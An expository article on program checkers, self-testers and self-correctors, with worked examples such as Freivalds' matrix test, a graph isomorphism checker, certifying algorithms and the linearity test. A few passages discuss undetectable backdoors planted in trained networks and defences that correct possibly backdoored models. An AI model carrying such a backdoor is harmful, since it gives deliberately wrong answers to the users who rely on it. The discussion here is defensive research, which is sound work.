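# Program checking, self-testing and self-correction for verifying the outputs of untrusted models

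## The problem of using a program one cannot trust

Program checking, self-testing and self-correction are methods for getting reliable answers from a program that may be wrong, without reading its code. Theoretical computer scientists developed them around 1990, mostly for programs that do arithmetic and algebra. The question behind them comes from Manuel Blum, Michael Luby and Ronitt Rubinfeld, who presented their work in 1990 and published it in full as *Self-testing/correcting with applications to numerical problems*. Suppose a user is given a very fast program P that is supposed to compute a function f. The program is a black box, so the user can only give it inputs and read its outputs. When can the user trust its outputs?

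### What verification and testing leave open

Before 1990, programmers had two ways to judge whether a program was correct. Formal verification is a mathematical proof that the code computes the intended function f on every input. Ordinary testing runs the program on sample inputs and compares the results with known correct answers. *A Guide to Self-Testing/Correcting Pairs* (Warmbrand, 2003) describes the problems with each.

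A proof of correctness is nearly always far more complex than the program itself, and it gets harder as the function gets more complex. It covers only one program, so a faster program for the same function f needs a new proof. It also covers only the code, so a faulty compiler or chip can still cause a wrong answer.

Testing a program P is easy but proves little. If P takes two 64-bit numbers, it has 2^128 possible inputs, too many to test. A program that errs on one input in a million has about a 99.9% chance of passing a thousand random tests. Testing also requires correct answers to compare with, and these often come from another program. Warmbrand points out that a coding mistake in P is likely to appear in the other program too. Even if P passes many random tests, it may still be wrong on the one input a user cares about.

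Verification is harder still for a trained neural network. A proof needs an exact statement of f, but for many tasks given to networks, such as deciding whether a tax return is fraudulent, nobody can write one down and there are only labelled examples. A network is also a very large array of numbers adjusted by training, rather than code with parts whose purpose one could follow in a proof. Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir showed in 2022 that an attacker can in some cases plant a backdoor (deliberate wrong behaviour on selected inputs) that no efficient inspection can find without breaking standard cryptography. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) starts from that result and returns to the methods of the 1980s, which do not depend on inspection.

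### Black-box access and two kinds of guarantee

A tool that needs only black-box access to P works equally well for any other program that purports to compute f, including programs nobody has written yet. The classical theory does make one assumption about P, which is that it is static, meaning that its output depends only on the current input, not on earlier ones. *On Checkers, Self-Testers, and Self-Debuggers* (Mori and Itoh, 1994) states this assumption explicitly.

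A worst-case guarantee holds for every input, while an average-case guarantee holds for most inputs drawn from a stated distribution. The error rate δ, the fraction of inputs on which P differs from f, is an average-case measure, so P can have a low δ and still be wrong on many inputs. For example, a program that adds two whole numbers between 0 and 999 has a million possible input pairs, so an error rate of 1% leaves 10,000 pairs on which it is wrong. Since P is static, a user who needs one of those pairs will get the same wrong answer every time she asks. If the faults are accidental, she may never encounter one, but a low δ does not protect her if somebody chose where to put them.

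Randomised algorithms, which make some choices at random and give the right result with high probability, offer a way to close this gap. The probability is over the algorithm's own random choices, not over the inputs, so this guarantee can hold for every input and every P, including one that an adversary wrote.

### Three tools, shown on addition modulo n

Let f(x, y) be addition modulo n, which adds two whole numbers between 0 and n − 1 and keeps the remainder after dividing the sum by n. With n = 12 this is clock arithmetic, where 9 + 5 makes 2. All sums and differences below are modulo n.

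Addition is only an example here. The tools below use addition themselves, which would break the rules if addition were the real target, because the theory requires a tester or corrector to do something different from computing f outright. Warmbrand gives the usual safeguard for testers, which is that the tester must run faster than any correct program for f, not counting its calls to P. The same techniques work for modular multiplication, modular exponentiation and matrix multiplication over a finite field, where an addition takes very little time compared with computing f.

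A self-tester takes the program P and outputs "pass" or "fail". With high probability, it outputs "pass" if P's error rate is at most δ₁ and "fail" if the rate is at least a larger threshold δ₂. Between the two thresholds, either output is allowed. The tester for addition needs no list of right answers, because it only compares P's outputs with one another. It draws two random pairs, (x₁, y₁) and (x₂, y₂), and tests whether P(x₁ + x₂, y₁ + y₂) equals P(x₁, y₁) + P(x₂, y₂), as it must if P adds correctly. A program that returns x + 2y also passes this test every time, though it is wrong whenever y is not 0. The tester therefore also raises one of the two inputs by 1 and tests whether the output rises by 1. The x + 2y program fails this second test when y is raised, because its output rises by 2. The tester repeats both tests many times and counts the failures. Few failures plausibly imply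 a low error rate, but proving this is the hard part of the subject.

A self-corrector takes P and an input (x, y) and, if P's error rate δ is low enough, outputs f(x, y) with high probability. This holds for every (x, y), including those on which P is wrong. For addition, the corrector picks two random numbers u and v, queries P at (u, v) and at (x − u, y − v), and adds the two outputs. If both outputs are right, the total is u + v + (x − u) + (y − v), which is x + y. Whatever x and y are, each query on its own is equally likely to be any of the n² possible pairs, so P errs on each with probability δ, even if it always errs on (x, y). This is a random self-reduction, a rule that recovers f(x) from values of f at random points.

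A checker also takes P and one input, but it outputs "correct" or "incorrect" as a verdict on P's answer to that input. In the definition that Mori and Itoh use, a checker must output "correct" with probability at least 2/3 if P is right on every input, and "incorrect" with probability at least 2/3 if P is wrong on the input in question. The definition allows either output when P is right on this input but wrong on another. For addition, a checker can run the self-tester first and output "incorrect" if P fails. If P passes, the checker runs the self-corrector and compares the result with P(x, y). The self-test is necessary because the corrector's guarantee does not hold for a program that is mostly wrong. Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld proved that this method works for any function that has a tester and a corrector, so long as the tester fails every program too faulty for the corrector to correct.

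### How repetition shrinks the error

The corrector for addition makes two queries, and a single trial can go wrong if P errs on either. By the union bound, the probability that at least one of several events happens is no more than the sum of their separate probabilities. This holds even if the events are dependent, as the two errors may be here because u and v determine both queries. A trial therefore errs with probability at most 2δ, which is 0.1 if P is wrong on 5% of inputs.

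One wrong answer in ten is too many for most purposes, so the corrector runs many trials with fresh random numbers and outputs the most common result. With 21 trials, the majority can be wrong only if at least 11 trials err. If each errs with probability 0.1, the chance of this is the sum, for k from 11 to 21, of

C(21, k) · 0.1^k · 0.9^(21 − k),

where C(21, k) is the number of ways to choose k trials out of 21. The sum comes to about 1.4 in a million, and nearly all of it is the term for exactly 11 errors. So a program that is wrong on one input in twenty yields, for 42 queries, an answer that is wrong about once in 700,000 uses at worst.

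The failure probability falls exponentially with the number of trials. Reaching a target β takes a number of trials proportional to log(1/β), so moving from one in a million to one in a million million only about doubles the work. The error rate of each trial matters more. If each trial errs with probability 1/3, as the definition of a checker allows, a majority vote of 21 trials is still wrong 5.6% of the time. At 1/2, more trials no longer reduce the failure probability, which is why this corrector needs a program with an error rate below 1/4. The trials must also be independent, so each uses fresh random numbers, because a static program run 21 times on the same input gives the same answer each time.

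Goldwasser and colleagues give a variant in which P does all the arithmetic, including subtraction. To compute x + y, their corrector picks a random number u, calls P to get x + u and y − u, and calls P again to add the two results. They suppose that P is wrong on 15% of inputs, scattered at random. The union bound over three calls then limits the chance of a wrong answer in each trial to 0.45. Because this is only just under half, the vote converges slowly, and the standard estimate, Hoeffding's inequality, requires about 2,800 trials rather than 21 to guarantee an error rate of at most one in a million. The vote still converges unless the faults happen to cluster around x and y, which is very unlikely.

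That variant depends on the assumption that faults are scattered at random, because one of its three calls always has x as its first number. An attacker who made P wrong on every addition that begins with x would spoil only a 1/n share of all additions, too few to notice in the average, but the corrector would fail on x every time. The version with both u and v avoids this because each query is uniform over all pairs, so the chance that a query hits a fault depends only on the share of pairs that are faulty, wherever the attacker puts them.

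### From cryptography to machine learning

Rūsiņš Freivalds devised the earliest well-known randomised check of this general kind in the late 1970s. To test whether a matrix C is the product of A and B, he multiplied by a random vector r and compared A(Br) with Cr, which takes much less computation than multiplying the matrices again.

Random self-reduction came from cryptography. Erata, Paradise and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Randomized Reductions*, credit the first definition to Goldwasser and Micali in 1984, who wanted to show that certain encryption schemes are hard to break on average if the underlying problem is hard in the worst case. Self-correction uses such a reduction to convert a program that succeeds on most inputs into one that succeeds on all of them. Cryptographers reason in the other direction, that if no method solves the problem on every input, then no method solves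 it on most inputs. Goldreich (2019), in *On the Impact of Cryptography on Complexity Theory*, traces the wider study of probabilistic proofs to cryptography as well.

The best known of those proofs is the interactive proof, which dates from the mid-1980s. A verifier with little computing power questions a powerful prover that it does not trust. An honest prover can convince the verifier of a true claim, but no prover can convince it of a false one except with small probability.

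Blum and Kannan (1989), in *Designing Programs That Check Their Work*, introduced the checker as an application of this idea, with the program in the prover's place. Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld added self-testers and self-correctors in 1990. In a 1991 paper, Richard Lipton showed how widely random queries can be applied. His simplest example, reproduced in *Systematic Use of Random Self-Reducibility against Physical Attacks* (2024), is a program P for the function f(x) = x. Instead of P(x), one computes P(x + r) − P(r) for a random r. His general result covers polynomials over a finite field (a finite set of numbers in which one can add, subtract, multiply and divide). If the degree d is small compared with the size of the field, the values at d + 1 random points determine the value at any chosen point.

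For some time after that, the tools were probably more useful in complexity theory than in software. In the early 1990s they became parts of probabilistically checkable proofs, which a verifier can check by reading a few randomly chosen places. In these proofs, a long table of values takes the place of the program. The verifier tests whether the table is close to a linear function or a low-degree polynomial, and uses self-correction to get reliable values even if the table contains some errors.

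In 2024, Goldwasser and colleagues brought the approach back to machine learning by applying random self-reduction to models that may contain a backdoor. They assume nothing about the model that the user cannot verify directly, and their other assumptions concern the true labels, which the attacker does not choose. Similarly, the corrector in the addition example relied on an identity that addition satisfies and needed P only to be right often enough.

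Someone therefore has to find such an identity for each new function, which experts did by hand for forty years. Erata and colleagues have automated part of the search. Their system, Bitween, samples a program at related random points and fits equations to the results. It found self-reductions for 43 of 80 benchmark functions using linear regression and a fixed set of query patterns, and for 64 when language-model agents proposed new patterns. Its discoveries include the first known self-reduction for the sigmoid, an S-shaped function common in neural networks. But mathematicians already have definitions for all 80 functions, and they have none for the fraud label on a tax return.

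## Program checkers: judging a single output

A checker does less than a self-corrector. It accepts or rejects a single output P(x), but doesn't supply a better answer if it rejects.

### What the two verdicts mean

Blum and Kannan defined a checker for f as a randomised algorithm C that takes an input x and a confidence parameter k, which is a positive whole number, and can query P on any inputs. Kompella and Adleman (1991), in *Fast Checkers for Cryptography*, reproduce the original definition. It sets two conditions, which must hold for every program P that halts on all inputs, for every x and for every k:

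1. If P(y) = f(y) for every input y, then C outputs "correct" with probability at least 1 − 2^(−k).
2. If P(x) ≠ f(x), then C outputs "buggy" with probability at least 1 − 2^(−k).

With k = 20, each error probability is at most about one in a million. Replacing 1 − 2^(−k) with 2/3 gives an equivalent definition, because running the checker repeatedly and taking a majority vote raises the success probability to 1 − 2^(−k).

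Neither condition covers a program that is right on x but wrong on some other input, so the checker may call P "buggy" even when P(x) is right. That verdict is strong evidence that P errs somewhere, and a user who gets it should not rely on P(x), but it does not establish that P(x) is wrong. A verdict of "correct" applies to the output P(x), since a wrong P(x) passes with probability at most 2^(−k). An attacker who wrote P can make the checker reject right answers as often as he likes, but the same bound limits his chance of getting a wrong one accepted.

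For functions with a yes/no answer, we can't require the checker to accept every right answer regardless of what P does on other inputs, though that would be more convenient. If we ran such a checker with a program that outputs "yes" on every input, it would output "correct" exactly when the true answer is "yes", apart from its small error probability. It would then be computing f without help from P, so it would be of little use as a checker.

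### Why the checker must be faster than the function

Every computable function f has a trivial checker, which runs a correct program for f and compares its output with P's. To exclude it, Blum required the checker's own running time, not counting the time P takes to answer queries, to be of lower order than the time needed to compute f. This means that the checker's time divided by the time to compute f must shrink towards zero as inputs grow. For most functions, nobody knows how fast the best possible algorithm is, so in practice the checker is compared with the best known one. Kompella and Adleman use the word "fast", in quotation marks, for checkers that pass only this weaker test.

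Besides saving time, the rule is meant to make the checker use a different method from P. Ergün, Kannan and Kumar point out in *Spot-Checkers* that a checker that runs faster than any correct algorithm for f must differ from all of them. A different method makes the checker less likely to repeat a mistake in P, although the rule does not guarantee this.

Kompella and Adleman's checker for modular exponentiation satisfies the rule. The function, a^b mod m, is the main operation in RSA encryption, and the best known method for computing it takes a number of multiplications proportional to log b. The checker uses the identity a^b · a^c = a^(b+c). It picks a random exponent c and tests whether P's answers for b and c multiply to its answer for b + c. If P is wrong at b but right at c and b + c, this test catches the error when m is prime and, with some extra work, when m is not prime. The checker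 must therefore first make sure that P is right for most exponents. Computing the powers directly would take as long as computing the function itself, so the checker tests only very short exponents directly, then uses P's answers on those to test exponents twice as long, and so on. A 2,048-bit exponent takes 11 doublings, and in general the number of multiplications grows only with log log b.

This rule is about growth, so it is of little use for judging any particular size. A count of the steps in their algorithm at k = 20 gives more than 10,000 multiplications for a 2,048-bit exponent in the first of its two testing phases alone, while computing the power from scratch by repeated squaring takes about 3,000.

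In *Program Correctness through Self-Certification*, Namjoshi and Zuck object to the rule for a different reason. The rule compares the checker with an algorithm for f, but they think the comparison should be with the specification that the output has to meet. Under the rule, a new and faster algorithm for f could disqualify a checker that had not changed. They would rather call a method efficient if it is simpler than checking the output against the specification directly.

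A more basic objection is that the checker is also a program and may be wrong. However, a wrong answer reaches the user only if P errs on x and the checker accepts the result. If the checker wrongly rejects good programs, users will complain and somebody will investigate. Accepting wrong outputs is the more dangerous fault, and testers can look for it by giving the checker outputs they know are wrong.

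Checkers are also often short enough to be formally proved correct, even when P is too complex for that. Rizkallah reports in *A Simpl Shortest Path Checker Verification* that she and her colleagues had verified checkers from LEDA, a popular library of graph and geometry algorithms, using the theorem prover Isabelle/HOL and the code verifier VCC. Such proofs seem to me a good safeguard against coding mistakes in the checker.

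 It does not help if the checker's author misunderstood f, because the proof would then be about the wrong function.

### Freivalds' test of a matrix product

Suppose P multiplies two 1,000 × 1,000 matrices A and B and returns a matrix C. The schoolbook method computes each of the million entries of AB with 1,000 multiplications, or 10^9 in all. Freivalds' test avoids computing AB:

1. Draw a vector r of 1,000 entries, each 0 or 1 with equal probability.
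2. Compute Br, and multiply the result by A to get A(Br).
3. Compute Cr.
4. Reject C if the two vectors differ anywhere.

Since A(Br) equals (AB)r, a correct C always passes. Multiplying a matrix by a vector takes 10^6 multiplications, and a trial does this three times, for a total of about 3 × 10^6.

An example shows how a wrong C can pass the test. Let A have rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let B have rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The product has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but suppose P returns a C with 51 in place of 50. With r = (1, 1), A(Br) is (41, 93) and Cr is (41, 94), so the test rejects C. With r = (1, 0), both vectors are (19, 43) and C passes, because the 0 in r multiplies the column that contains the error.

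For any wrong C, the chance of passing is at most 1/2. Let D = AB − C, which has at least one nonzero entry, say d in row i and column j. C passes only if every entry of Dr is 0, including entry i. If the other entries of r are fixed, changing the j-th from 0 to 1 changes entry i of Dr by d, so at most one of the two choices can make it 0. This argument holds for every nonzero D, so the bound doesn't depend on how many errors C has or who introduced them.

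After 20 independent trials, a wrong C passes with probability at most 2^(−20), or about one in 1,050,000. The trials take 6 × 10^7 multiplications in total, which is 6% of the number in the schoolbook product. Recomputing randomly chosen entries of C would be a much weaker check. With as many multiplications as one trial uses, a user could recompute 3,000 of the million entries and would have a 0.3% chance of finding a single wrong one, compared with 50% for one trial of Freivalds' test.

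P must return C before the checker draws r, because an attacker who knew r in advance could add errors that cancel, so that Dr = 0. Wasserman and Blum's *Software reliability via run-time result-checking* suggests that checkers in real-time systems generate and store their random bits ahead of time. This is harmless against accidental bugs, but the stored bits must be kept secret from an attacker.

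The test does more than the definition requires, because it never queries P again and so accepts a right answer even if P is wrong on every other input. This is consistent with the argument about yes/no functions, because the output here is a million numbers that the checker can test directly. The test also satisfies the efficiency rule, since its work grows as n² for n × n matrices, while the work of the fastest known multiplication algorithms grows as roughly n^2.37.

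### Graph isomorphism

A yes/no answer gives a checker much less information, as when a program decides whether two graphs are isomorphic. A graph is a set of points, called vertices, with edges that join some pairs of them. Two graphs G and H are isomorphic if relabeling the vertices of G can make its edges exactly those of H. With 50 vertices there are about 3 × 10^64 ways to relabel, and nobody knows an algorithm that decides every case in polynomial time. Blum and Kannan's checker runs in polynomial time, not counting the time taken by the program it checks, and uses a different procedure for each answer.

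If P answers "yes", the checker uses P to find the relabelling. It marks the first vertex of G by attaching a distinctive cluster of extra vertices to it. It then attaches the same cluster to each vertex of H in turn, and asks P each time whether the two marked graphs are isomorphic. When P answers "yes", the checker pairs the two vertices, leaves the marks in place and moves on to the second vertex of G with a different cluster. If P answers "no" for every candidate, its answers are inconsistent, and the checker outputs "buggy". For 50 vertices this takes at most 50 + 49 + … + 1 = 1,275 queries. The checker then tests the relabelling without using P, by comparing all 1,225 pairs of vertices. If every pair agrees, G and H are certainly isomorphic, even if some of P's answers were wrong.

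If P answers "no", there is no relabelling to find. The checker instead tests whether P can really tell the two graphs apart:

1. Flip a coin to choose G or H, and relabel the chosen graph at random to get a new graph K.
2. Ask P whether G and K are isomorphic.
3. The answer should be "yes" if K came from G and "no" if it came from H. Output "buggy" if it is not.
4. Repeat k times, and output "correct" if P passes every round.

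If G and H are not isomorphic and P is right everywhere, P passes every round. If P's "no" was wrong, G and H are isomorphic, so random relabellings of G and H have the same distribution. K then contains no information about the coin, and P's answer matches the coin with probability exactly 1/2 in each round. The chance of passing all k rounds is 2^(−k). This check is an interactive proof with P as the prover.

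The "no" procedure also illustrates the gap in the definition. A program that outputs "no" on every input is right when given two non-isomorphic graphs, but it fails the first time the coin chooses G, so a 20-round check almost always rejects it. The checker has to reject it, because the program would give the same answers if the graphs were isomorphic.

### Programs that return a proof with each answer

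Checking would be easier if P returned the relabelling along with its "yes". In *Certifying Algorithms* (2010), McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues argue that programs should routinely do this. A certifying algorithm takes x and returns an output y and a witness w, an easily checked proof that y is right for x. The checker reads x, y and w and doesn't need to query P again. The programmer has to change the program to produce w, whereas Blum and Kannan were mainly concerned with programs in their standard form.

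Suppose, for example, that a program claims the greatest common divisor of 252 and 198 is 18. A user can confirm that 18 divides both numbers, but 9 also divides both, so this check doesn't show that 18 is the greatest. An extended version of Euclid's algorithm also returns the numbers 4 and −5, for which 4 · 252 − 5 · 198 = 18. Any common divisor of 252 and 198 divides the left side, so it also divides 18 and cannot be larger than 18. The user can check this without knowing how the program found 4 and −5 or why such numbers always exist.

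The idea became a design principle for the LEDA library after a bug. In 1991 LEDA acquired a program that decided whether a graph is planar, meaning it can be drawn in the plane without edges crossing. The algorithm was well known and correct, but in 1993 a researcher sent Mehlhorn and Näher, who ran the project, a planar drawing of a graph that the program had declared non-planar. They needed some days to find the mistake. The program already returned an embedding with each "yes", but it gave no evidence when it answered "no".

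They fixed this using Kuratowski's theorem that every non-planar graph contains one of two small forbidden patterns, possibly with extra vertices along the edges. The new version returned the pattern as its witness. At first, its running time grew with the square of the graph's size, while the old program's grew only in proportion to it. They later found a certifying algorithm that was as fast as the old program.

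McConnell and colleagues count more than a hundred certifying algorithms, including ones for most problems in an introductory course. They also prove that any deterministic program with a formal proof of correctness can be made to certify its outputs in a weak sense, with at most a constant-factor slowdown. They call this construction artificial, and it doesn't help with programs that haven't been proved correct.

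In compilers, producing witnesses can take much less effort than writing a full proof. One step in many compilers rewrites a program so that each variable receives a value only once. Namjoshi and Zuck describe two efforts to ensure that a version of this step, about 1,000 lines long, preserves what the program does. A full proof took about 10,000 lines in the proof assistant Coq and more than a person-year. In the other effort, programmers spent three person-weeks adding 200 lines that output a witness for each run, in the form of a correspondence between the states of the old program and those of the new one. Unlike the proof, the witnesses cover only the runs that actually happen, but those are the runs a user depends on.

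Solvers for logical formulas work the same way. If a formula is satisfiable, the solver returns variable values that make it true. If it is unsatisfiable, many solvers return a step-by-step proof in a standard format called DRAT. Each step is easy to check, but the whole proof may be extremely long. Software verification tools have also adopted witnesses, and *Certifying Software Verification* (Beyer, 2025) cites a second version of the tools' common witness format, published in 2024.

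A witness gives certainty if the checker is deterministic, and it works even for a program with memory, since the checker makes no further queries. But the program's author has to provide for witnesses, because a user with only black-box access cannot add them to a finished program. Developers can, however, train a model to supply proofs. Some answers, such as "no" for graph isomorphism, have no known short witness, so the checker still needs random queries for them.

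### Building cheaper checkers by composition

For nearly twenty years, researchers designed checkers one function at a time, each around some special property of f. In *A (De)constructive Approach to Program Checking* (2008), Goldwasser, Gutfreund and colleagues found a method that works for whole classes of functions. They measure complexity by circuit depth, the number of layers of elementary operations that must run one after another. Depth corresponds to running time on a machine with as many parallel processors as it needs.

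The class RNC^i contains the problems that randomised circuits of polynomial size can solve in depth proportional to (log n)^i, where n is the length of the input. Goldwasser, Gutfreund and colleagues proved that every problem in RNC^i that is hard enough, in a sense explained below, has a checker in RNC^(i−1). The checker therefore reduces the depth by a factor of log n. The result covers problems such as graph connectivity, perfect matching (pairing up all the vertices of a graph along its edges) and isomorphism of graphs in which each vertex has only a few edges.

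The method is to let P do part of the checker's work, and to check that work with a second, shallower checker. The trivial checker, which computes f itself, shows how this saves depth. If i = 2 and the input has about a million bits, then log n is 20 and the trivial checker's circuit has about 400 layers, ignoring constant factors. This circuit can be cut into 20 slices of 20 layers each. The theorem requires f to be hard enough that a constant-depth circuit can translate any computation as shallow as a slice into a question about f. The checker can therefore send each slice to P as a query and check P's answer with a checker for shallow computations, whose depth stays constant however large the input is. This reduces the 400 layers to 20 times a constant. The checkers for shallow computations are the difficult part, and they use techniques from cryptography.

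The same paper gives constant-depth checkers for matrix multiplication, inversion, determinant and rank. Earlier checkers for these problems had nearly logarithmic depth, and all except those for multiplication also needed a library of programs for other matrix functions. The new checkers query only the program under test, so a user can check an untrusted determinant program without obtaining the others.

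This reduces depth but not necessarily the total number of operations, so a user without many parallel processors may gain nothing. A checker built from the trivial checker also contains most of a correct algorithm for f, split into pieces. It satisfies the efficiency rule, but it gives weaker protection against a mistake shared by P and the checker, because its designer has to get that algorithm right.

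## Self-testing: measuring how often a program is wrong

A checker judges one output at a time. Before using a self-corrector, a user also needs to know whether P's error rate δ over all inputs is low. A self-tester can check this without a list of correct answers by testing whether P's outputs satisfy an identity that correct outputs would satisfy.

### Two thresholds

As in the addition example, a self-tester must pass programs with δ ≤ δ₁ and fail those with δ ≥ δ₂. It may give the wrong verdict on such programs with probability at most β, which the user chooses. The thresholds must differ because the tester checks only a sample of P's outputs, and no sample of reasonable size can distinguish an error rate of 1% from one of 1.0001%. Magniez's *Multi-Linearity Self-Testing with Relative Error* gives a general recipe for building a tester. It starts from a randomised test that good programs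 (δ ≤ δ₁) fail with probability at most a, and bad programs (δ ≥ δ₂) fail with some larger probability, at least b. The tester runs this test many times and outputs "fail" if the share of failures is above (a + b)/2. The number of runs is proportional to (a + b)/(b − a)², so a narrow gap between a and b requires many runs. With a = 1%, lowering b from 2% to 1.1% multiplies the number of runs by 70.

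Showing that good programs rarely fail the test is usually easy, but it is difficult to show that every bad program fails it often, including programs whose errors are consistent with one another.

### The linearity test

A function f is linear if f(x + y) = f(x) + f(y) for all x and y. Multiplication by 2 modulo n is an example, since 2(x + y) = 2x + 2y. The definition applies to any group, which is a set with an operation that behaves like addition and can be undone by subtraction. Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld proposed a test with three queries:

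1. Draw x and y independently and uniformly at random.
2. Query P at x, y and x + y.
3. The test fails if P(x) + P(y) differs from P(x + y).

As Magniez points out, this takes only two additions, while computing a linear function modulo n takes a multiplication.

Let ρ be the probability that P fails the test, and let ε be P's distance from the nearest linear function, meaning the fraction of inputs on which the two differ. Each of the three queries is uniformly random, so by the union bound ρ ≤ 3ε. Conversely, the theorem shows that for any finite group in which the order of addition doesn't matter, if ρ < 2/9, then ε ≤ 3ρ/2. Bellare, Coppersmith and colleagues derive this form of the theorem from the original analysis in *Linearity Testing in Characteristic Two*. *A General Framework for Low Soundness Homomorphism Testing* (2025) reports that Ben-Or, Coppersmith, Luby and Rubinfeld later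 proved a similar result for all finite groups, with the same threshold.

A program that fails 1% of its tests agrees with some linear function on at least 98.5% of inputs. A second bound narrows this estimate. The test always fails if exactly one of its three queries is an input where P differs from the nearest linear function, which happens with probability at least 3ε − 6ε². Since the theorem limits ε to at most 1.5%, a failure rate of 1% means that ε is between 0.333% and 0.336%. For small error rates, the failure rate is almost exactly three times the distance ε.

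The number of tests doesn't depend on the size of the group, so longer inputs don't require more tests. *Stability of approximate group actions* (2020) uses a weaker form of the theorem, in which a program at distance ε, for ε up to 1/3, fails each test with probability at least ε/2. If the tester rejects P at the first failure, about 2 ln(1/β)/ε tests are enough. Catching a program at distance 1% with 99.9% confidence takes about 1,400 tests.

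Anyone who sees x and y can predict the third query, x + y. This is harmless if P is static, but an adversary who could change P's answers during the test might tamper with the answer at x + y. *Homomorphism Testing with Resilience to Online Manipulations* (2025) analyses a test whose last query is less predictable. The test draws 2k random inputs, gives each a random plus or minus sign, and queries P at the signed total. P(total) should equal the total of P's outputs with the same signs. With 20 inputs, there are about a million sign combinations. A program at distance ε fails this test with probability at least the smaller of (2k − 3)ε/3 and 1/16.

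### The proof by majority vote

Magniez credits the proof to Don Coppersmith. It constructs the nearby linear function g from P itself. For each x, g(x) is the most common value of P(x + y) − P(y) over all inputs y. If P were linear, all of these values would equal P(x). The proof shows that g is linear and close to P when ρ < 2/9.

*More than 2/3 of the votes agree, for every x.* Take two random voters, y and z. Their votes are equal if P(x + y) + P(z) = P(x + z) + P(y). Both sides equal P(x + y + z) unless P fails the linearity test on (x + y, z) or (x + z, y). Each of these pairs is uniformly random, even though x is fixed, so the two votes agree with probability at least 1 − 2ρ, which is more than 5/9. Let q be the share of votes for the winning value. The chance that two votes agree is at most q, so q is more than 5/9. That chance is also at most q² + (1 − q)², which doesn't exceed 5/9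 for any q between 1/3 and 2/3, so q is more than 2/3.

*g is close to P.* If P(x) differs from g(x), then for more than 2/3 of the values y, the vote from y differs from P(x) and P fails the test on the pair (x, y). The failure rate ρ is therefore at least 2/3 of the fraction of inputs on which P and g differ, so this fraction is at most 3ρ/2.

*g is linear.* Fix any x and y, and draw a random z. Consider three votes:

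- g(x) = P(x + y + z) − P(y + z), the vote of y + z at x
- g(y) = P(y + z) − P(z), the vote of z at y
- g(x + y) = P(x + y + z) − P(z), the vote of z at x + y

Each equation fails for fewer than 1/3 of the choices of z, so at least one z satisfies all three. Adding the first two then gives g(x) + g(y) = g(x + y). Since z doesn't appear in this equation, it is true regardless of z, and the same argument works for every x and y.

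The threshold of 2/9 comes from this last step. We are sure that all three equations can hold together only if each fails less than a third of the time, and the first step guarantees this only if ρ < 2/9.

### Coppersmith's counterexample

A better proof could not raise the threshold. Coppersmith found a program that fails exactly 2/9 of its tests and is far from every linear function. In a small version of it, P takes a number modulo 9 and rounds it to the nearest multiple of 3:

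| x | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P(x) | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 0 |

P fails the test only if x and y both leave remainder 1 when divided by 3, or both leave remainder 2. For example, P(1) + P(1) = 0 but P(2) = 3. For every other pair, the rounding errors in P(x) and P(y) add up to the error in P(x + y). Each of the two failing cases has probability 1/9, so ρ = 2/9. No linear function agrees with P on more than three of the nine inputs, so ε = 2/3. The theorem therefore does not hold at ρ = 2/9, where it would require ε to be at most 1/3.

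The example also shows that a worse program can fail fewer tests. By the bound 3ε − 6ε², any program at distance 1/4 fails at least 37.5% of its tests, while Coppersmith's, at distance 2/3, fails about 22%. This matters little in self-testing, because a program that fails 22% of its tests would be rejected anyway. It matters more for probabilistically checkable proofs, where better bounds at high failure rates lead to stronger results about which problems are hard to solve even approximately.

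Those proofs mostly use a special case in which the counterexample doesn't arise. The input is a string of n bits, the output is one bit, and addition is modulo 2 in each position. Each linear function is then a parity, which outputs 1 exactly when a fixed set of positions contains an odd number of 1s. For this case Bellare and colleagues proved that ρ ≥ ε, with no threshold, so a program that fails 40% of its tests must agree with some parity on at least 60% of inputs. They also showed that any program at distance 1/4 or more fails at least 45/128 (about 35%) of its tests, and that this bound is the best possible.

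The proof that ρ ≥ ε uses Fourier analysis instead of voting, and Raskhodnikova (2020), in *Sublinear Algorithms*, gives a short version. For each parity s, let c(s) be the fraction of inputs on which P agrees with s minus the fraction on which it disagrees. The largest c(s) is 1 − 2ε, since the nearest parity disagrees with P on a fraction ε of inputs. The squares of the c(s) add up to 1, and the probability that P passes the test is 1/2 plus half the sum of the cubes of the c(s). The sum of the cubes is at most the largest c(s) times the sum of the squares, which is 1 − 2ε, so P passes with probability at most 1 − ε.

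### Linear but wrong: the generator test

Suppose f(x) = 2x modulo n and P returns 3x. Like the program that returned x + 2y instead of x + y, P passes every linearity test but is wrong on every input except 0.

The remedy is again to raise the input by 1. If the user knows that f(1) = 2, the tester can draw a random x and test whether P(x + 1) = P(x) + 2. The program that returns 3x fails this test every time. In other groups, the tester adds generators instead of 1. Generators are elements that can be added and subtracted to produce every element of the group, so a linear function's values on them determine it everywhere. Modulo n, 1 alone generates the group.

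Querying P at 1 and checking for the answer 2 would not be enough, because a program could return 2 there and 3x everywhere else. Such a program almost always fails a test that uses a random x.

This second test takes few runs because the tester only has to distinguish a failure rate close to 1 from one close to 0. Let g be the linear function nearest to P. If g is not f, then g(1) is not f(1), and P can pass only if it differs from g at x or at x + 1, which happens with probability at most 2ε. If g is f, P fails with probability at most 2ε.

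Warmbrand reproduces the constants for a tester of modular multiplication with thresholds δ₁ = 1/864 and δ₂ = 1/16. When β is one in a million, the tester runs about 17,500 linearity tests and outputs "fail" if more than 1/144 of them fail. It also runs 487 generator tests, with a cutoff of 1/4. The total is about 53,500 queries, whatever the modulus. The thresholds are consistent with the bounds above. A program with error rate 1/864 fails at most 3/864, or 1/288, of its linearity tests. The original analysis by Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld showed that ρ is at least 2/9 of ε, which is 1/72 when ε is 1/16. The cutoff of 1/144 is twice 1/288 and half of 1/72.

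Integer multiplication doesn't need a generator test, because its linearity test already includes a product that the tester computes itself. The test adds the two random numbers modulo 2^n and corrects for the carry. With n = 4, 9 and 12 add up to 21, which is 5 with a carry of 16. For y = 2, the test compares P(9, 2) + P(12, 2) with P(5, 2) + 16 · 2, and the tester computes 16 · 2 by shifting the binary digits of y. A correct program gives 42 on both sides, but one that returns 3xy gives 126 and 62.

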